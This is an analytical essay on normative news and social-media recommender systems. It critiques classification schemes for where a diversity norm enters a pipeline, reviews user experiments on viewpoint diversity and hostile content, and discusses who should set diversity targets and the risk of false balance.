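No subclass covers a system in which a normative model feeds only engagement-based re-ranking. Class 1.1 excludes systems with a re-ranking step, and Classes 1.2 and 1.3 require at least one normative re-ranking step. This omission is serious because the re-ranking could cancel the model's normative effect, yet the system would still be labelled Class 1, which implies high normative power. A Class 1.4 would cover such systems and warn people about them.

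Heitz also gives conflicting rules about data. In a footnote, a Class 0 system moves to Class 2 when it gains a normative re-ranking step, but in the later guide to applying the labels, a Class 2 system must not have stratified data. Under the second rule, the news site's combination of balanced data and greedy KL re-ranking would have no class, since Class 0 excludes re-ranking and Class 1 requires a normative model. The footnote is the better rule, and it matches the formal definition of Class 2, which mentions only the model and the re-ranking steps.

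The same footnote moves a Class 0 system to Class 3 as soon as the system gains a normative metric. If the news site balanced its data and then measured the result with RADio, its power rating would drop from high to none. But Heitz says elsewhere that Class 3 systems have no normative features at earlier stages, which would exclude this one. Combining labels would be simpler. The site could then report "0 + 3" and, after adding greedy KL, "0 + 2.1 + 3".

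Even combined labels would not record the order of the steps. A Class 2.2 system might apply the norm last and meet its target, or apply it first and have its effect undone by a later click-based step. The labels also omit how many steps follow the norm and how much weight each one has.

The weight given to the norm matters most when one score combines both goals. In the earlier NAILS example, the football reader had a 20% probability of choosing a politics article. A weight of 0.01 on the norm raises this to 20.2%, and a weight of 0.99 raises it to 36.2%. If any normative term is enough to make a step normative, both versions are Class 2.1. Someone who treats the two terms as separate objectives might put both in Class 2.2. Either way, the two versions get the same label, even though one hardly changes the probability. Class 1 has the same problem, since SentiRec's training loss rewards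 correct click predictions as well as variety in tone.

Heitz acknowledges that systems with several objectives are harder to classify, and that the scheme assumes people can tell which objectives belong to N, the set of normative objectives. Cobbe and Singh (2019), in *Regulating Recommending*, call all recommender systems inherently normative because somebody designs each one to produce a desired outcome. If N were that broad, maximising clicks would be a normative objective and every click model would be Class 1. Heitz's narrower definition avoids this but leaves disputed cases to discussion, because values have to suit particular users and topics, and any definition reflects its author's convictions.

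This reply is reasonable, but it undermines Heitz's claim that the labels are unambiguous and that anyone can verify them by inspecting the code. For example, the news site's rule of one article per topic makes a click-based system Class 2.1 if the editors adopted it on principle, but the system has no normative class if they only wanted to prevent boredom.

Heitz names presentation as another omission. Two sites that recommended the same five articles would get identical labels, even if one printed the case against the tax under a large photograph and the other hid it behind a "more" button.

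For an audit, a short description of the pipeline would be more useful than a class number. The news site could state that a click model picks 50 candidates, greedy KL then chooses five according to a published party target, and no later step changes the list. The labels are better suited to sorting many research papers, where a reader first needs to know roughly what kind of system each one describes.

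### The "low" rating for re-ranking

The Zurich experiments of 2025 give good reason to revise Heitz's low rating for Class 2. Greedy KL met the party target as exactly as D-RDW on all three datasets. Although Heitz and colleagues list EPD, a filter meant to give parties equal exposure, among the models, it did much worse. Its party Gini coefficient was 0.667 on the Danish data, 0.850 on MIND and 0.733 on NeMig, compared with 0.250 for greedy KL. On NeMig, EPD was no better than the best plain click model. EPD may have used different target shares, so the comparison is inexact, but applying a norm at the model stage does not guarantee a strong effect.

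D-RDW's lists gave Danish readers more news events in common than any re-ranked lists did, which supports Heitz's rating. The German data are evidence against it. NRMS with a re-ranker that penalises articles resembling those a simulated reader has clicked had the lowest fragmentation score of any method, 0.521, compared with 0.737 for D-RDW. The re-ranked lists were poor in other respects, however, since about 99% of their articles had the same tone.

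Heitz's low rating rests on the fact that a re-ranker can only use the candidates it receives, so it should depend on how many there are. Suppose the target requires two articles against the carbon tax, 5% of the pool qualifies and the click model picks candidates without regard to their position on the tax:

| Candidates per reader | Readers with at least two articles against the tax |
|---|---|
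| 20 | 26% |
| 50 | 72% |
| 100 | 96% |

All three systems are Class 2.1, yet the first misses its target for most readers and the last nearly always meets its target. Normative power therefore varies within the class. A developer would learn more from the number of candidates and the share with each label than from the class.

### Classification by democratic model

In Heitz's scheme, a system's class deliberately does not depend on whether its norm is good. A state broadcaster could set a target of 100% articles that praise the government, and its re-ranker would belong to Class 2.1, just like one that gives the opposition equal space. Classifying systems by Helberger's four models of democracy takes their purpose into account. For example, Li and colleagues describe D-RDW as deliberative, and Heitz and colleagues describe PLD, the filter for shared issues, as participatory.

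This kind of label helps an outlet choose its target and its metrics. In *Recommenders with a mission*, Vrijenhoek and colleagues change the reference distribution to suit the model. If 70% of the political articles in the pool present the government's view and 30% the opposition's, a participatory list of ten should have seven government articles and three opposition articles, a deliberative list five of each, and a critical list three government and seven opposition. The best possible score is then always zero, unlike in RADio, which compares every list with the pool.

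Recommenders with the same label can still work differently. If three parties make up 60%, 30% and 10% of the pool, one critical editor could reverse the order and aim for 10%, 30% and 60%. Another could make each party's space inversely proportional to its share, which gives about 11%, 22% and 67%. Vrijenhoek and colleagues also point out that the recommendations should be balanced as a whole and that each list need not cover every opinion. D-RDW applies its target to every list, so two deliberative recommenders could give the same reader very different articles.

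Researchers do not fully agree on what each model requires. In 2020, Vrijenhoek and colleagues wanted a critical recommender to have low fragmentation, so that everyone would hear about the same injustices, but their 2022 table does not include this requirement.

The liberal label is especially easy to claim. According to the 2024 version of the RADio paper, by Vrijenhoek and colleagues, most current recommenders follow the liberal model inadvertently, because they focus on personal preferences. A company could therefore call its click model liberal without changing it, even if the system doesn't meet the liberal model's other requirements.

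Labels based on theories of democracy often don't apply outside news. LinkedIn's re-ranking by gender has a clear norm and a clear stage, but it does not implement a theory of how citizens should inform themselves. The same is true of the uniform target in the NAILS experiment, which gave crime and entertainment equal space.

### Open, curated and closed recommending

Cobbe and Singh classify recommenders by the platform's role in sourcing the content, regardless of the algorithm or its goal. Open recommending draws mainly on material that users post or that software collects automatically, as on YouTube and Facebook. Curated recommending draws on material that the platform has chosen or licensed, as on Netflix and Spotify. In closed recommending, the organisation recommends only what it has produced or commissioned.

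The invented news site is closed if it recommends only its own articles. If it licenses articles from two regional newspapers, it becomes curated. If it turns into a forum where most items are readers' posts, it becomes open. It stays open even if moderators remove posts that break the rules, because nobody reviews posts before they enter the pool.

Cobbe and Singh designed these categories for regulation. A law that named particular techniques, such as collaborative filtering, would not cover the techniques that replaced them, whereas the source of the content is easy to establish without seeing any code. They consider open recommending the biggest contributor to problems such as disinformation and violent extremism, since it can amplify material that no editor has approved. In Verfassungsblog's *Regulating Recommending* (2022), they propose banning a platform from open recommending if it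 repeatedly fails to limit the spread of such material. During the ban, the platform would also lose its protection from liability for the content it recommended.

However, editorial control does not guarantee diversity. A newspaper that publishes nine columns in favour of a carbon tax for every one against it and a public broadcaster that gives both sides equal space both count as closed systems. A regulator concerned about viewpoint diversity would also need to look at the recommendation lists.

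Developers can also use the categories to see who can fix a shortage of articles. A closed outlet with too few articles by the tax's opponents can commission more, and a curated one can license them. An open platform depends on what its users post, and its software has to label material that no editor has read.

Since each scheme classifies a different feature, systems that match in one can differ in another:

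| System | Stage of the norm | Democratic model | Source of content |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-RDW at a newspaper that recommends its own articles | Class 1 or 2 | Deliberative | Closed |
| NAILS at the same newspaper | Class 2, or 1 if built into the model | None | Closed |
| LinkedIn's ranking of job candidates | Class 2 | None | Open |
| MySky | Disputed, because one score combines both goals | Closest to liberal | Open |

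A programmer looking for re-ranking methods would group LinkedIn's system with NAILS, since both adjust a model's output towards target shares. A regulator using Cobbe and Singh's categories would group LinkedIn's system with MySky, because users supply the material on both. The editors of a deliberative newspaper would find D-RDW the most relevant of the four, regardless of the stage it is classified under.

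## What these systems do to the people who use them

Only tests with people can show whether they read the articles, notice the variety or feel differently about their opponents afterwards. A label such as Class 2.1 records only where a norm enters a pipeline, and a RADio score measures only what the finished lists contain. Several of the news experiments tested systems that followed a norm alone. Most of the social media experiments were larger but tested systems that combined a norm with engagement ranking, because the researchers had to start from feeds that the platforms had already ranked for engagement.

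### News apps with a political target

The Zurich researchers had tested ideas like those in PLD and EPD with readers in two studies. For the earlier one, *Benefits of Diverse News Recommendations for Democracy* (Heitz, Lischka et al., 2022), they built a phone app that carried articles from major German-language Swiss outlets and hid which outlet each came from. For five weeks, 28 people got articles from across the political spectrum, with slightly more from the centre. Another 35 got articles that matched their own politics, and 88 got the newest articles first.

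The diverse feed was fully norm-aware, since it selected articles to match a target distribution without predicting clicks. Readers' behaviour affected the selection only through the articles' political labels. Each label was the average political position of the people who had read the article for more than ten seconds, with triple weight for those who liked it.

The three groups used the app about equally and found it about equally useful. They also rated its variety similarly, so readers of the diverse feed apparently did not notice that it was diverse. One reason may be that the newest-first feed was already fairly diverse. The average distance between a reader's politics and the articles they read was 0.21 in the matched group, 0.35 in the newest-first group and 0.43 in the diverse group.

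At the end, participants rated the statement "I can relate to opinions that differ from my own political views" on a five-point scale. Heitz and colleagues report more tolerance in the diverse group, especially among conservatives. Their regression places readers on a scale from 0 (conservative) to 1 (liberal), and its coefficients give the effect of the diverse feed, compared with the newest-first feed, as

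Effect on tolerance = 1.443 − 2.567 × position

The most conservative reader gains 1.44 points in tolerance, a reader in the middle of the scale gains 0.16, and the most liberal reader loses 1.12, which the paper describes only as a smaller increase. With 28 people in the group, the estimates at both ends are uncertain. The researchers asked about tolerance only after the five weeks, so the groups may have differed from the start. The study found no effect on political knowledge or participation.

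The later study, *When Recommender Systems Select Political News* (Lischka, Heitz and colleagues, 2023), took place during state elections in Lower Saxony, Germany. It gave 65 people an app that showed news in order of publication and 78 people an app that put news about small parties first. The second app was also fully norm-aware. Its users read more about the Greens, the Liberals and other small parties. The groups differed in what they knew about the Liberals and the far right, but not in their party preferences.

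More people in one group than in the other voted for the Social Democrats, but the researchers attribute this to the voters' existing and later preferences for that party, not to the app. If the app changed votes by changing preferences, controlling for later preferences could hide that effect, although the similar preferences in the two groups make this unlikely. With 143 participants, the study could easily have missed a small effect on votes.

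The accompanying paper, *Deliberative Diversity for News Recommendations* (2023), also reports that people who read a lot about a party sometimes changed the direction of their attitudes towards the party's issues. Those people chose how much to read, so this finding is weaker evidence about the recommender than the comparison between the two apps.

### Viewpoint re-ranking on Blendle

*Operationalizing Framing to Support Multiperspective Recommendations of Opinion Pieces* (Mulder, Inel and colleagues, 2021) reports a larger test on Blendle, a Dutch news aggregator. The software searched each opinion piece for four elements of a frame: the problem, its causes, a moral judgement and a proposed remedy. It then estimated how much any two pieces differed on each element.

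For two weeks, 2,076 people who often clicked on recommendations saw three further opinion pieces below certain articles. One group got the three most relevant pieces on the same topic. For the other group, MMR chose pieces from a pool of articles on that topic, purely for their differences in framing.

Among readers who finished the original article, clicks per set of three recommendations fell from 0.31 with the relevant pieces to 0.25 with the diverse ones, and clicks per recommended piece fell from 0.11 to 0.087. Both drops are about a fifth, but only the first was statistically significant. Mulder and colleagues call reading behaviour in the two groups largely comparable, which understates the drop in clicks. Their description does fit what readers did after clicking, since people in both groups were about as likely to finish a piece and to mark it as a favourite.

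Presentation mattered more for the diverse pieces. Those with a photograph got 3.1% more clicks, and those with more "hearts" from other readers also did better, while neither feature had a significant effect in the other group. Readers may rely on such cues when a headline has no obvious connection to what they have just read. The test covered a narrow range of news, with 18 of the 24 original articles about the coronavirus, and nobody asked readers whether the recommended pieces seemed to offer different views.

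### Unnoticed variety and user control

The editors of NU.nl, a free Dutch news site, worried that personalisation would narrow the range of topics each reader saw. *Enhancing Diversity in News Recommendations Increases Click-Through Rates* (Verachtert, Falk and Bauer, 2026) describes a two-week trial of several remedies on the site. The most successful took twice as many personalised articles as the list needed and repeatedly removed the one whose text was most like the others. This mixed system increased differences in wording and subject, which are not necessarily differences of viewpoint.

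With the diversified list, the click-through rate rose from 11.61% to 11.91%. A cruder method that rotated through the site's six sections lowered it to 10.74%, because many readers got articles from sections they did not care about. In a follow-up survey of about 180 people in each of two successive weeks, readers rated the diversified list as more relevant (3.69 out of 5, against 3.38). They rated its variety slightly lower (3.48 against 3.67, not a statistically significant difference), although the average similarity between articles, as measured by the software, had fallen from 0.17 to 0.11.

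An outlet that wants readers to know a dispute has several sides therefore cannot rely on its selection of articles alone. It may also have to group the articles under a heading or label their positions. This could make readers less open to opposing views, since Heitz and colleagues suggest that their readers may have accepted such views partly because nobody had told them about the experiment.

Giving readers control, as feeds with sliders such as MySky do, does not necessarily widen what they see. In *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?*, Liu, Shivaram and colleagues (2024) gave 51 Americans a political news recommender with sliders for topic and political stance, and another 51 the same recommender with only up and down votes. The recommender predicted up-votes and also matched each user's stated politics. People in both groups steered it towards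 less politically diverse articles. The sliders made users more aware of how one-sided their recommendations were. Many who started with extreme articles moved towards the centre, but some who started near the centre moved towards an extreme.

### Fewer hostile posts on X

Social media researchers have often focused on hostility instead. They usually measure affective polarisation, meaning dislike of the other party, with a "feeling thermometer" on which people rate their warmth towards a party from 0 to 100 degrees.

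*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science* in 2025, describes an experiment with 1,256 American users of X. A browser extension sent each person's feed to a language model, which checked political posts for eight attitudes, such as hatred of the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts that expressed at least four of these counted as hostile, and they made up about 11% of the posts people saw.

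The experiment lasted ten days, and the extension left feeds unchanged for the first three. Over the next week, it moved hostile posts far down the feed for some participants and added more of them for others, while control groups kept their usual feeds. The system was mixed, because X's own algorithm still chose and ordered all the other posts.

People who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.15 to 4.06. People who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder. Each estimate is only just significant, but the effects are similar in size and opposite in direction, which makes chance a less likely explanation. In short surveys inside the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts also reported about five points less anger and four points less sadness. The differences in anger and sadness had disappeared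 by the final survey.

The researchers found no significant change in how long people spent on X or how many posts they wrote, liked or reposted. About three quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that the team removed nothing from the feeds because of possible concerns about censorship. Users could still reach the hostile posts by scrolling far enough, but exposure fell by 91%, so the same method could not reduce it much further.

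### Five rankings on three platforms

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used a similar extension for longer and on more platforms. They followed 9,386 Americans on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 presidential election, and compared the platforms' usual rankings with five alternatives:

| Ranking | Change to the feed | Effect on polarisation index |
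|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moves up posts and comments that show compassion, curiosity or reasoning | Lower, not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moves down insults, attacks on identity and moral outrage | −0.042 standard deviations |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaces political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives take unexpected positions | Lower, not significant |
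| Diverse Approval | Replaces political posts with ones that a language model expects both Republicans and Democrats to value | Lower, not significant |
| Add News | Inserts articles on the user's topics from 95 credible outlets of varied politics | −0.044 standard deviations |

All five were mixed systems because each started with the 30 to 50 items that a platform had ranked for the user. The two Bridging versions, however, ignored engagement when they reordered those items.

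The polarisation index fell by an average of 0.027 standard deviations across the five, which would move a typical user from the 50th percentile to the 51st. The gap in warmth between a person's own party and the other one narrowed by 1.5 degrees, which Stray and colleagues equate with about two and a half years of the long-term rise in American polarisation. Part of the narrowing came from people feeling less warmth towards their own party, so the figure is not directly comparable with the 2.11 degrees on X, which measures only warmth towards the other party.

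General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100. Empathy with the other party, support for partisan violence, well-being and knowledge of the news did not change significantly. The lack of a significant change in news knowledge is surprising for Add News, whose designers wanted people to learn more.

Active use fell by about 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, and rose by 19 on X. Stray and colleagues conclude that a ranking can be better for society without being worse for business. The rise on X supports this for that platform, though the gain was small and participants reported slightly worse experiences overall. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes accounted for most of that decline. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's own account, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, offers two possible reasons. The rankings had not gone through a cycle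 of user testing, and more news about the other side may be depressing.

The extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media mainly on their phones, so a platform could probably achieve a larger effect than the experiment found. Conversations, quizzes and similar one-off treatments reduce the thermometer gap by 5.4 degrees on average, but their effects wear off, whereas a platform can keep a new ranking in place permanently.

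### Quieter extremes on Bluesky

Bluesky lets outsiders build whole feeds, so researchers could design their own instead of reordering posts a company's algorithm had chosen. William Brady and colleagues assigned 2,000 Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election (Northwestern University, 2026). One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, one showed the newest posts first, and one "diversified extremity" by giving less weight to politically extreme users.

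According to Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling*, the third feed showed less from the accounts that engagement algorithms tend to amplify. It did not select a range of political views, although its name suggests viewpoint diversity. Brady says in the article that the team made no top-down decision about content, but choosing filters that reduced toxicity and promoted constructive dialogue is a decision about content. This feed comes closest to being fully norm-aware among the platform experiments, because all its known components serve a norm.

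*Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* reports that the extremity feed had 6–7% less emotional, moralising and us-against-them content than the engagement feed. Its users judged more accurately what other people consider acceptable in political discussion, and they enjoyed Bluesky at least as much as before. Their animosity towards the other party did not change significantly.

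After the election, the engagement feed raised users' estimates of how much the parties dislike each other by about 4.5 points compared with the newest-first feed. A platform could apparently avoid some harm by dropping engagement ranking, even without adopting a normative objective.

### A controlled test of beliefs

The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users* ("SoMe" is short for social media) describes an experiment in which a Copenhagen-led team held the supply of posts constant. First, 500 Americans, half liberal and half conservative, voted on 72 short posts about six topics. Another 1,000 people then stated their beliefs on the same topics, saw feeds of three posts and stated their beliefs again.

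The researchers compared five ways of choosing the posts. A "bridging" ranking favoured posts that both liberals and conservatives had approved of, and an "intelligence" ranking favoured posts likely to make the group's judgements more accurate. Both were fully norm-aware, although they used votes as their data. Of the other three methods, one chose posts at random, one by total engagement and one by approval from the reader's own political side.

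In the experiment, bridging-based ranking increased agreement between liberals and conservatives on some topics. The intelligence ranking made factual judgements more accurate than random or engagement-based selection. Ranking posts by approval from the reader's own side produced the most polarised and least accurate beliefs, yet readers rated those posts as more insightful. A publisher that used such ratings to measure quality would therefore have chosen this ranking. Participants answered straight after reading three posts, so the effects may not last.

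### Diversity, hostility and backfire

A common objection to viewpoint diversity is that opposing views can "backfire" and harden the opinions they challenge. Piccardi and colleagues note that large experiments have found that showing people more content from the other party can decrease or increase polarisation. In one experiment cited by Stray and colleagues, people subscribed to news outlets from the other side, and the gap between their feeling-thermometer ratings of the two parties narrowed by 0.96 degrees. Stray and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment with Meta, which showed Facebook users less content from like-minded sources and found no effect on polarisation.

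These experiments changed how much people saw from each side. The X experiment changed how hostile the posts were, and its results suggest that hostility is the more promising target. The hostile posts that researchers added agreed with the participant's politics, so people grew colder towards their opponents after reading more from their own side. An ally's insult to opponents of a carbon tax might harden a supporter of the tax more than a calm case against it would.

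The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team explains the Facebook result in a similar way. Showing people more content from the other side does not ensure that any of it improves understanding between the two sides. When users see less from like-minded sources, they could instead see more posts about football, or more posts by the other side's angriest members.

No experiment has varied diversity and hostility independently. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge came closest. One of its rankings, Add News, widened the range of sources, and another, called "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic", reduced hostility. Their effects were almost the same size, but Add News also made the feed more factual, and the study was too small to distinguish the rankings' effects. The news site could run the experiment with four versions of its carbon tax list, combining either one-sided or balanced views with either a hostile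 or a calm tone.

These recommender systems may backfire with some readers and some content, but on present evidence they usually don't. All five rankings in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge reduced measured polarisation, though only two of the reductions were statistically significant. The Zurich regression is more worrying because the estimated effect on tolerance turned negative for liberals. An outlet that tests a diverse list should compare results across political groups, because a favourable average could hide a negative effect on one of them.

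### Position and like counts

Page design also affects which articles people choose from a balanced list. D'Ignazi, Starnini and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Choice Model of News Selection*, asked 370 Americans to pick one article from a list of ten on each of four political topics, which gave 1,480 choices. Every list was balanced, with two articles from each of five political positions ranging from far left to far right. The articles appeared in random order, and 204 of the participants also saw randomly assigned numbers of likes and shares. The experiment tested page design and did not use a recommender.

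They modelled the chance that a reader picks an article as

P(article) = exp(U) / Σ exp(U), where U = stance + β × (10 − rank) + γ × ln(likes)

Here the sum covers all ten articles, and the stance term measures how much readers with one political stance favour articles with another. The article at the top of the list got 17.8% of clicks and the one at the bottom got 7.8%. The article with the most likes got 21% and the one with the fewest got 7.2%. Like counts alone predicted choices better than either position in the list or political stance did.

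These figures allow a rough estimate for a list of ten articles on the carbon tax, five on each side, shown to readers with no preference between the sides:

| Treatment of the five articles against the tax | Their share of clicks |
|---|---|
| Mixed evenly with the others, same like counts | 50% |
| In the bottom five places, same like counts | 39% |
| Mixed evenly, but with the lowest like counts while the others have the highest | 26% |
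| In the bottom five places, with the lowest like counts | 18% |

All four lists meet a target of equal space if space is measured by the number of articles. The like counts are a particular problem for a minority view. If most of the site's readers support the tax, articles in favour will collect more likes, which will then attract even undecided readers. An outlet could hide the counts on political articles, or give the less popular side some of the top places.

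Effects outside the experiment may differ, because participants had to choose exactly one article and could see whether each leaned left, centre or right. The like counts also ranged from a few to around a thousand, a wider gap than many news sites would show. D'Ignazi and colleagues caution that their evidence concerns the size of the displayed counts, since they did not randomly assign people to see counts or not.

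### What offline scores cannot predict

The same clicks can be used to check the position weights in offline measures. Under RADio's weights, the bottom five articles in a list of ten would get only 22% of the attention, and under the gentler logarithmic weights they would get 35%. The estimate from actual choices is 39%. The steeper weights may fit better in an ordinary feed, where people stop reading when they like. An outlet can find out which weights fit its own readers only by recording how they respond to different orders.

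Offline relevance scores can be poor predictors of how users respond. On Blendle, choosing articles for viewpoint diversity alone cut the relevance score by more than half, from 0.58 to 0.27, but clicks per set fell by only about a fifth. The offline diversity score rose from 0.55 to 0.79, but it compared topics and relied partly on the same topic model as the re-ranker. It also did not reflect that the software had begun to recommend a few unusual articles repeatedly.

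A click log cannot show whether a reader understood the case against a tax, or whether an angry column made that reader think worse of the people who oppose the tax. Behaviour in live tests is also a limited guide to these effects, because engagement on X barely changed while users' feelings towards the other party did. A publisher that adopts a norm for the sake of public debate therefore has to survey its readers before and after the change.

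### Effects on what people post

Nearly all of these experiments treat the supply of content as fixed, but writers adapt to what a ranking promotes. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people learn from engagement-based ranking which messages spread, and that this gradually changes the content available to everyone. A feed could therefore have little effect on any one reader's opinions over a few months and still make public discussion worse.

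If so, a ranking that rewarded constructive posts might improve what people post. Stray and colleagues expect journalists and politicians to adapt to such a ranking, and less polarised users to share less polarising material. They therefore think their experiment underestimates the effect of changing the ranking across a whole platform.

There is no direct evidence that these systems affect the supply of toxic content. In the X experiment, participants did not post significantly more or less, and on Bluesky the feeds did not significantly change how often people engaged with toxic content. Only 13.6% of the Bluesky participants ever engaged with it, and the most active 5% accounted for three quarters of that engagement. A ranking that calms the typical user may therefore have little effect on the supply unless it also changes the rewards for this small group.

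Neither experiment could change those rewards. A politician with a million followers has no reason to write differently because a few hundred of them have installed a browser extension. If posters did adapt, campaigners could learn to phrase the same attacks in the compassionate tone that a classifier scores highly. To measure how ranking affects what people write, researchers would have to change it for an entire community, posters and readers together, and compare its posts over the following months with those of a similar community that kept the old ranking.

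## Who chooses the norm, and how the choice can go wrong

Greedy KL met the Zurich party target to three decimal places, and it would meet a target written by a ruling party just as closely. Anyone who can edit the target can change what every reader sees. Without firing an editor, a news site's owner with investments in oil could reduce the share of political articles shown that argue for the carbon tax from half to a third.

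Readers might not notice, since people in the Zurich phone experiment gave very different feeds similar ratings for variety. The Lower Saxony study was too small to show whether such a feed could shift a few votes, which can be enough to decide a close election. DSA Observatory's *Reclaiming the Algorithm* cites Poland's last presidential election, decided by 1.8%, as a case where manipulation could matter. That warning concerns outsiders who exploit engagement ranking, which an owner who controls the target would not need to do.

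### Three balanced feeds

A target can favour someone and still look fair. Suppose five parties compete in a country that elects members of parliament by constituency, so seats do not match votes. The news site wants to give each reader 20 articles about the parties and considers three rules:

| Party | Carbon tax | Votes | Seats | Articles, equal shares | Articles, by seats | Articles, by votes |
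|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governing party | For | 40% | 60% | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| Main opposition | Against | 30% | 25% | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Greens | For | 15% | 5% | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Farmers' party | Against | 5% | 10% | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| New party | Against | 10% | 0% | 4 | 0 | 2 |

Each rule is defensible. Equal shares let voters compare every option, seats show who can pass or block a law, and votes show what citizens asked for. But the governing party gets its largest share of articles when they are allocated by seats, the main opposition when they are allocated by votes, and the three small parties when shares are equal. Which side of the tax dispute gets more space also depends on the rule. Parties that support the tax get 8 of the 20 articles with equal shares, 13 by seats and 11 by votes.

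The governing party could also exploit equal shares by registering its youth wing as a sixth party, which would raise its combined share from a fifth to a third. If shares were based on seats, the extra exposure could help the largest party win more seats and so get even more exposure. Shares based on votes stay fixed until the next election, so a party founded since the last one gets no exposure, however popular it has become.

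No formula avoids all of these problems. An outlet can at least choose its rule well before an election, publish it and keep it until voting ends, so that nobody can adjust it in response to opinion polls.

### Five candidates for the decision

Editors have the oldest claim to choosing the norm. They already decide which story leads the front page, and in a free press they do so independently of the state. Møller Hartley and Petrucci worry in *Diversifying for Democracy* that editors are losing this role to computer scientists because diversity is being treated as a design problem. The main objection to letting editors choose is that they tend to share their outlet's slant and answer to its owner. Editors also disagree about what diversity means, as researchers found at three Dutch public media organisations. When there are many outlets, that disagreement is useful, because a bad target at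 one newspaper affects only that newspaper's readers.

The case for letting a large platform choose the norm is that it holds the data, runs the code and carries articles from many outlets, so it can find opposing views that a single newspaper lacks. However, it earns money from the ranking it would be judging, nobody elected it, and its mistakes reach far more people than an editor's. *A Right to Constructive Optimization* argues that the largest platforms perform a public function, so people have a claim on them as citizens as well as consumers.

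Anyone who values autonomy will naturally want users to choose the norm. Prem, Neidhardt and colleagues (2023), in *Digital Humanism and Norms in Recommender Systems*, want users to control how a system models them, ideally with personalisation software that is separate from the service supplying the content. A reader could then use the same settings on different news sites. The objection, which also applies to MySky's sliders, is that the people a norm is meant to reach can switch it off.

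User controls also have to work as people expect. On 13 October 2026, Meta announced that Facebook users could describe their interests in their own words. Meta combines these instructions with its existing signals. In *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, Trattner (2026) asks what happens when the two conflict. Someone might read about a friend's illness for two weeks, ask to see no more about it, and then start seeing it again after opening one related article. Trattner proposes that an explicit pause should last for its full stated period unless the user changes it, and adds that people who never open the settings still need safe defaults, even if the controls are good.

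Legislators have a mandate from voters, and in Europe they also have a duty to protect media diversity. Under Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, states are its "ultimate guarantor", and van Drunen and Vrijenhoek (2025) argue that this duty extends to the conditions outlets need to build good recommenders. But legislating the norm could let a parliamentary majority set its opponents' exposure. In the example above, the government could pass a law requiring shares based on seats and take 12 of the 20 places. A safer law would regulate the procedure, for instance by requiring platforms to publish their targets and leave them unchanged during a campaign. In the United States, any such law would also have to survive a First Amendment challenge.

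A panel of ordinary citizens has no seats to defend or advertising to sell. Under the Australian proposal, a representative panel would rate articles, but a panel could also hear from parties and journalists and then choose the shares. The majority on a panel could still give the minority too small a share, and whoever drafts the options could leave out equal shares.

Who should choose the norm depends on how easily people can go elsewhere. Editors can reasonably set the target for one newspaper, because readers can pick up another. For a platform that most of a country uses, a citizens' panel following a procedure fixed by law would be a better judge than the company or the government, which both have more to gain from the result. Users could still adjust their feeds, subject to a guaranteed minimum such as one article a week from each side.

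### The charge of paternalism

A football reader who gets a column on the carbon tax instead of a match report may ask who decided that they needed it. The usual reply is that someone also chose to rank articles by engagement. Prem and colleagues observe that recommenders follow implicit norms, which come from the purpose their owners build them for and often amount to maximising profit. Removing the column would not make the feed neutral, since even a newest-first list favours outlets that publish a lot.

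The reply is correct, and it means the news site has to defend whatever ranking it uses, but the site could still show readers less respect by using a quota for political articles than by using a click model. Paternalism means overriding what people want for their own good. A company that keeps people scrolling to sell advertisements may be exploiting them, but it does not claim to know better than they do what they should read.

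Clicks may also be poor evidence of what people want. *The Right to One's Own Reasons* (2025) argues that social media algorithms often lead users to act on things that are not good reasons, or on reasons isolated from their wider commitments, and so put their autonomy at risk. If that is right, a platform cannot defend engagement ranking as simply respecting users' choices. But the remedy would be to find out what users want on reflection, as a liberal recommender would. The argument does not support a quota of articles that readers would still not want after thinking about it.

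A better defence against the charge of paternalism is that many norms exist for the sake of other people. LinkedIn's gender target serves job seekers, not recruiters. Equal exposure serves political parties, and how well a voter understands the carbon tax affects miners and tenants as well as the voter. A rule that protects others can be unjustified, but it is not paternalistic. The charge is much harder to answer when an outlet cuts celebrity news only because it thinks politics is better for its readers.

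A norm with a public purpose can still be wrong for an individual reader. Møller Hartley and Petrucci point out that many people use several news sources, so someone who reads only about football on one site may follow politics on another. Recommending more political articles to that reader would be unnecessary and might drive them away. The site can reduce this risk by asking readers what else they read. It should also tell them about the norm, even though this may make some less receptive to opposing views, because an outlet that has to hide its norm to make it work is manipulating people.

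### False balance

Equal space suits disputes about values, such as whether drivers or taxpayers should bear the cost of cutting emissions. It misleads when one side relies on claims with little evidence behind them. Suppose the site has ten articles against the carbon tax. Seven argue that the tax will hurt poor households or barely reduce emissions, and three deny that carbon dioxide warms the planet. The site labels all ten "against". A solver that must pick two of them and ranks by predicted clicks will pick two of the denials if those rank highest. The list meets its target, but readers may conclude that scientists are divided on a question they have settled.

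Allocating articles in proportion to expert opinion would not solve the problem in a short list. If 5% of the relevant experts hold a view, its share of a five-article list is a quarter of an article. The site could include one article presenting that view in every fourth list, but the view would then make up 20% of the list for each reader who got it.

To avoid false balance, the site needs to label claims as well as stances. Fact-checkers or software would identify the main factual claims in each article and rate the evidence for them. The site would then remove articles that rest on unsupported claims, leaving the seven that make a debatable case, before the solver applies the equal-space target. Removing the unsupported articles afterwards would give readers a one-sided list. The labels also need to distinguish articles that endorse a claim from those that report someone else making it,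 because readers should hear about it if the opposition leader denies that the climate is warming.

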